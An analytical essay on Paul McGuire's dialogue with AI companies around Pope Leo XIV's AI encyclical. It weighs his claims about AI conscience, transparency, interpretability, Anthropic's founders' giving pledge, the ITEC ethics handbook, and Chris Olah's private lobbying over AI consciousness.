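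Good conduct doesn't require the literal kind, so McGuire could give up the word and keep his practical claim. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would take their owners into traffic, and the owners are just as safe even though the dogs have no theory of the value of life. Similarly, a suicidal person who writes to a chatbot at night needs it to answer well, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

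Conscience would add two things that training may not supply: the ability to recognize that the training itself was wrong, and responsibility. If Claude does harm, nobody can sensibly blame Claude, so the blame falls on the people who made it and used it. Bryan makes a related claim, that the moral formation of AI is inseparable from that of its makers.

It would also be awkward for Anthropic if Claude literally had a conscience. In Catholic teaching, a person must follow the certain judgment of conscience even against authority. Under Claude's constitution, the model should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because its values may be flawed. That instruction is sensible for a system nobody fully understands, but it would be strange if Anthropic trusted Claude's conscience.

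Olah's remarks in Rome leave the question slightly open. He said that researchers find evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. "I don't know what that means," he added. Even if some of these states turn out to be feelings, that would not show that the models have moral judgment, since a frightened animal feels fear without it.

### Whose good, and what happens to the user

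Even if "conscience" is only an analogy, someone has to decide what counts as good, and religious traditions disagree about that. A model that followed Catholic teaching would treat assisted suicide as a grave wrong, while one that followed many secular ethicists would treat it as a choice a competent adult may make. McGuire told Gervasini's network that "every religious tradition needs to lean into this moment". Involving them all would spread the influence more fairly but wouldn't settle the answer. Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on many traditions. The Cosmos Institute notes that the model then reconciles their claims internally, before the user sees anything.

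PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that by October executives at multiple companies were seeking advice from various faith leaders, though some experts say "it isn't that simple". The Sufi teacher Llewellyn Vaughan-Lee declined an invitation to a gathering meant to steer AI models toward wisdom and compassion. He fears that AI will distance people further from what they can feel with their senses and soul.

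Others suspect that the influence runs the other way. Simon Willison (2026) posted a quip by Corey Quinn, who called Olah's effect on the encyclical the greatest act of "vendor lobbying" he had ever seen. Quinn's joke assumes that the company steered the pope, which Olah's seat at the presentation doesn't establish. But advisers who become friends with people at a company risk adopting its view of what the problem is, and McGuire calls Olah a dear friend.

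The Cosmos Institute's main objection is the most useful one for judging McGuire, because the institute accepts that formation is the right idea but asks why Anthropic applies it almost entirely to the machine. People bring a chatbot half-finished decisions, often before they know what matters to them. If it gives them a good answer each time, they get less practice at judging, and a better model makes deferring more tempting. When the institute put the question to Anthropic, Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had not measured whether Claude leaves users better able to think without it. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's work with religious and philosophical traditions, said the answer lay in wider society, beyond the AI labs.

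A tilt toward good could make this worse, because people have much less reason to check the advice of a chatbot that is reliably kind and sensible than of one that is sometimes cruel. Leo XIV wrote that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Rebecca Hamilton, *Pope Leo*, 2026). McGuire's account of formation explains how a model might come to give better moral advice, but not yet how the people taking that advice would keep forming their own consciences. Priests have long experience of helping people do this, in the confessional and elsewhere, and McGuire may have more to teach AI companies about it than about training Claude.

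## What he asks of technology leaders

McGuire's advice to AI executives is more about how their companies behave than how their models learn. He wants them to have good intentions, be open about their work, pay for safety, and accept that they can't base every decision on investors' returns.

### Good intentions and transparency

McGuire thinks many people in the industry, not only at Anthropic, already mean well. He told reporters after the encyclical's presentation that without good intentions "we're not going to get anywhere", but according to Crux he accepted that they are not always enough. In Santa Clara Magazine's *The Pope, AI, and Us*, Ann Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the Markkula Center, said that even well-staffed, well-meaning companies struggle to meet their own standards. She gave the example of Google, whose AI principles include being socially responsible, but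 which built a product that writes news stories and could undermine the finances of journalism.

McGuire asks technology leaders for transparency, which outsiders can check. "Transparency leads to accountability, and accountability leads to trust," he told Mares, adding that "with trust we'll have responsible AI."

Transparency, the first step, is sound as a minimum condition for accountability. If people don't know how companies develop these systems and what the systems are doing, McGuire asked, "how could we regulate them?" But a company can publish an embarrassing fact and carry on as before unless a court, a regulator or its customers penalize it.

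Accountability doesn't always lead to trust. A proper investigation may show that a company deserves less trust than it had, which is a good result for the public. *ITEC Principles and How to Use Them* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023) is more careful than McGuire here. It says that trust comes from trustworthiness, and trustworthiness from "a history of making the right choices for the right reasons".

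The last step seems backward, because responsible conduct ought to earn trust, and a company that people already trust may face fewer awkward questions. McGuire could mean that trust helps people share bad news. Pilots report near misses more readily when they don't expect punishment, and an engineer who finds a fault in an AI model needs similar protection. That would be a real benefit, but aviation also relies on inspectors.

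McGuire also asks for openness about how companies develop AI and about what their models are actually doing. A company can explain how it develops AI by publishing documents. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that anyone can criticize Claude's constitution or compare it with other companies' documents, because it is in ordinary language. Explaining what a model is actually doing is harder, because even its developer may not know.

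### Paying for safety

"We want them to understand it as much as possible," McGuire said of the companies and their models. Interpretability research aims at that understanding. When Crux asked why Anthropic had been the only AI company invited to speak at the presentation, he credited its attitude to safety and said that there are "only probably a hundred" interpretability engineers in the world, 60 of whom work at Anthropic.

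Crux gives no source for either number. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety of every kind. A hundred interpretability engineers could fit within that total, especially if McGuire was counting only companies. But he spoke first of the world and then of "the entire industry", which differ because universities and small firms such as Goodfire also employ interpretability researchers. The figure may have come from his contacts at Anthropic, and is best treated as a rough impression that the company has an unusually large interpretability team.

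He meant the number as praise, but it is also worrying, because if most of the people who can look inside a model work for one developer, few outsiders can check what that developer reports. McGuire said the Church wants other companies to spend as Anthropic does. By his own argument about transparency, he should also want some of that money to go to researchers outside AI companies.

### Guiding the market, and the 80 percent pledge

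"Capitalism needs human guidance," McGuire told the journalists in Rome, and said the pope was asking for exactly that. According to Mares, he reasons that the ethics can't be left to the market because trillions of dollars are flowing into AI and investors will demand returns. Amodei describes the same pressure from inside the industry. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilization finds it very hard to restrain it at all, and complains that American policymakers have mostly rejected even modest proposals.

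The guidance could be moral advice or law. Moral advice leaves a cautious company at risk of losing ground to its rivals, whereas a law would bind them all. Amodei wants a common legal framework for the race between companies in democratic countries. Mares calls McGuire skeptical of industry self-regulation, and McGuire clearly expects governments to regulate, but in his remarks in Rome he didn't back a particular law or say what a regulator should be able to forbid.

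He also gives ordinary people a part. "Even the non-user needs to use his voice," he said. It is hard to see how non-users can do this, since they have no subscription to cancel and must rely on elections, public protest or an invitation to a meeting.

Their most immediate worry is probably work. According to Nhip Cau Tam Giao, McGuire called people's fears about AI's effect on their jobs and children "well founded", but added that technology has always brought displacement. That precedent is less comforting if change comes quickly. In his essay, Amodei predicts that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

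McGuire also pointed to Anthropic's generosity. Crux reports him as saying that the company has vowed to give away 80 percent of its wealth, but the pledge came from Anthropic's seven co-founders and concerns their own fortunes, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Crux was paraphrasing, so the mistake may not be McGuire's. Amodei adds that employees have individually pledged shares "worth billions at current prices", and that the company has committed to matching those donations.

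The difference matters for his argument because a company that gave away 80 percent of its wealth would have much less to spend on the race to build stronger models. Founders who give away their shares leave the company as rich as before, and they have more to give the faster it grows. McGuire conceded that the remaining 20 percent is "a lot of money" and said he wasn't trying "to whitewash that". Amodei himself wrote that those at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only their wealth.

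### The ITEC handbook

These demands take practical form in *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, a handbook that McGuire's institute published in 2023. McGuire has said "we" published it, but he is not one of its three authors, José Roger Flahaux, Brian Green and Ann Skeet. Its anchoring principle is that a company's actions should be "for the Common Good of Humanity and the Environment". Under that principle are seven guiding principles and, under those, 46 more specific ones.

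| Guiding principle | One of the specific principles under it |
|---|---|
| Respect for human dignity and rights | People subject to an automated decision can get an explanation from a person |
| Promote human well-being | Care for vulnerable people has priority |
| Invest in humanity | Companies think about the long term |
| Promote justice, access, diversity, equity and inclusion | Economic inequality should not become too extreme |
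| Recognize that Earth is for all life | Companies use resources at a sustainable rate |
| Maintain accountability | Companies remedy harm even when they did not intend it |
| Promote transparency and explainability | Human beings oversee all machine systems |

The third row shows how a company is supposed to get from a principle to a decision. The principle is that investing in humanity requires long-term thinking. Flahaux and colleagues derive from it the rule that a company will not develop products faster than it can consider their ethical impacts and reduce the problems. To follow this rule, the company slows down development when a product is likely to make money soon and harm society later.

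Their case for slowing down rests partly on companies' self-interest, since a company that damages society eventually damages the conditions it depends on. This argument is weak when competition is strong, because the company that ships first keeps the profit while everyone shares the harm. They also leave the hardest part blank, writing in a passage they introduce as "very concrete" that a product with "W effect" might need "X mitigation". Their advice on addictive products is easier to use. The product could suggest a break or become "boring" after a while, and a manager can check whether it does.

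McGuire promoted the handbook as something a company of any size could use. "It's a how-to, a checklist," he told the San Francisco Examiner, in a quotation posted by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The handbook expresses more caution about checklists, calling rules "brittle" and comparing ethics to a legal system, which needs judges and juries as well as laws. What McGuire now says about forming a model's judgment is closer to that view than to his own description of the book.

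He told Gizmodo that year that the idea was to use the Vatican's power to bring together executives who had been telling him "we aren't ready". An early gathering, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", was held in Rome in 2019. McGuire said about 270 people attended, including company leaders and experts in robotics and cyberwarfare. VocabFire's *New Handbook Highlights Ways to Develop Tech Ethically* (2023) also reports that he said the guidelines are not just for Catholics.

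The principles support what he says, since a reader needs no religious belief to accept any of them. They are entirely voluntary, and the authors offer them as a roadmap for each company to adapt. McGuire said in Rome that the book brought "more and more feedback", which shows interest but not that any company delayed or changed a product because of the book.

### Why he wants to talk now

McGuire argues that action is urgent because AI is still "malleable". He contrasted it with the QWERTY keyboard in remarks reported by The Pillar, a Catholic news site. He said designers chose the layout because fast typists would jam a typewriter's metal bars. Computers have no such bars, but people kept the layout because it was already set.

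Historians dispute the story about jamming, but the keyboard layout certainly outlived the typewriter, because millions of people had learned it and nobody wanted to retrain. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a flaw in one version need not last. Business models, training methods and users' habits are more likely to become fixed. The same ease of change means that a company that accepts the Church's advice this year can drop it next year. McGuire's argument is a good reason to start early, and also a reason to want commitments that are difficult to reverse.

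McGuire sometimes sounds as if the decision to build advanced AI has already been made. "They are building our future, with or without us," he told journalists, but the AI and Faith biography describes his lifelong conviction that technology is "neither neutral nor inevitable". The two statements are consistent if he means that some form of advanced AI is coming and people can still choose which form. Amodei goes further and calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". If McGuire believes the industry will slow down, he disagrees on an important point with Amodei, who heads the company McGuire praises most.

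McGuire draws on a memory of Ireland to answer people who regard technology companies as the enemy. During the conflict in the North, he said, some held that anyone who talked to the enemy was the enemy. He called this view wrong because peace requires talking to perceived enemies. His argument has some historical support, since secret contacts preceded the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 and public talks alone might never have produced it. But those contacts led to a published text, which voters on both sides of the border approved, and an independent commission later checked that paramilitary groups had disposed of their weapons. The Church's talks with AI companies have produced no comparable agreement or independent checks.

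The comparison also doesn't address many critics' concern that McGuire may have become too friendly with the company to judge it well. They don't think he is betraying his side by meeting an enemy.

He also cited Martin Luther King's 1967 speech on the "fierce urgency" of the moment and on silence as betrayal. King was publicly attacking the Vietnam War, and doing so damaged his relations with President Johnson, who had signed the Civil Rights Act. The speech supports McGuire's call for Catholics to speak up, but it gives much less support to private conversations, which can leave the public hearing nothing.

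### Wisdom circles and the Vatican delegation

McGuire proposed, as a next step, what he calls "wisdom circles", where people sit at a table and listen to one another. On May 25 he said introductory meetings would begin the next day. He also hoped a Vatican delegation would travel to Silicon Valley to continue listening, and told The Pillar that this was "the first public step" after years of dialogue. A week later he told Gervasini's network that technology companies were searching for "wisdom".

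It is unclear what has come of either plan. The nearest thing to a wisdom circle was an October 29 meeting about AI between pastors, rabbis and ministers at the University of San Francisco, a Jesuit institution. Pho (2026) reports in *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* that no media were allowed. The meeting resembles the table McGuire described, but he has no known connection with it. In late September, he still thought religious leaders had time to make a difference, according to Cisneros.

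### Reputation, friendship and closed doors

Critics of the May presentation said the Vatican had in effect given Anthropic an award. Anthropic was the only AI company with a seat at the event, which the pope attended, and it filed to go public a week later. A Vatican official told reporters that there had been one place to offer and that choosing one company did not mean rejecting the others.

McGuire rejected the charge of "social washing", meaning that Anthropic might use the Vatican to clean up its reputation. "The greatest risk is to do absolutely nothing," he said. But the Vatican could have met Anthropic without giving it a platform, or put several companies on stage with some of their critics. His reply justifies talking to Anthropic but not inviting it as the only company.

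Cardinal Michael Czerny, who advised the pope on the encyclical, gave The Pillar a better defense. He said the Church is testing the companies' goodwill, and if the dialogue fails, it can say that the other side wasn't playing fair. That works only if a participant is willing to say so publicly.

The New York Times reported on September 29 that Chris Olah was so alarmed by the pope's position against AI consciousness that he proposed pulling Anthropic out of the encyclical's launch, according to Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. The encyclical teaches that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain". Once in Rome, Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. He went ahead with his speech because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's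 *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026).

Some of this counts in Olah's favor. A company that cared only about its image would hardly have considered giving up a seat beside the pope over a point of philosophy. The lobbying also failed, since the pope had already signed the text and did not change it. But the public heard about walking together in May and learned about the lobbying from a newspaper four months later. McGuire did not mention the lobbying when he described his "dear friend" to reporters, and it is unclear whether he knew about it at the time. If he didn't, the friendship gave him less insight into the company than he may have thought.

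The newspaper also described months of private meetings with religious scholars, many of them under nondisclosure agreements. *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026), a critical commentary by a Catholic writer, singles out an April dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant. The guests received a coffee mug, among other gifts. Friendship and access probably influence people's judgment more than a mug does, and McGuire has had plenty of both. Olah said in Rome that AI labs need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". McGuire said of Anthropic that "they are trying their hardest", and that it would be "morally reprehensible" for the Church not to partner with the people developing AI.

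Privacy can let an engineer who is frightened by what a model does tell a priest what she would never tell a reporter, and McGuire says people in the industry have come to him with such fears. Companies have a weaker case for privacy because they are asking the public to trust them. His own institute's handbook says that "closedness and secrecy harm trust". It is unclear whether McGuire has signed a nondisclosure agreement. He could follow the handbook without betraying anyone's confidence by publishing the dates of his meetings with AI companies, who pays for them, and which advice the companies turned down.
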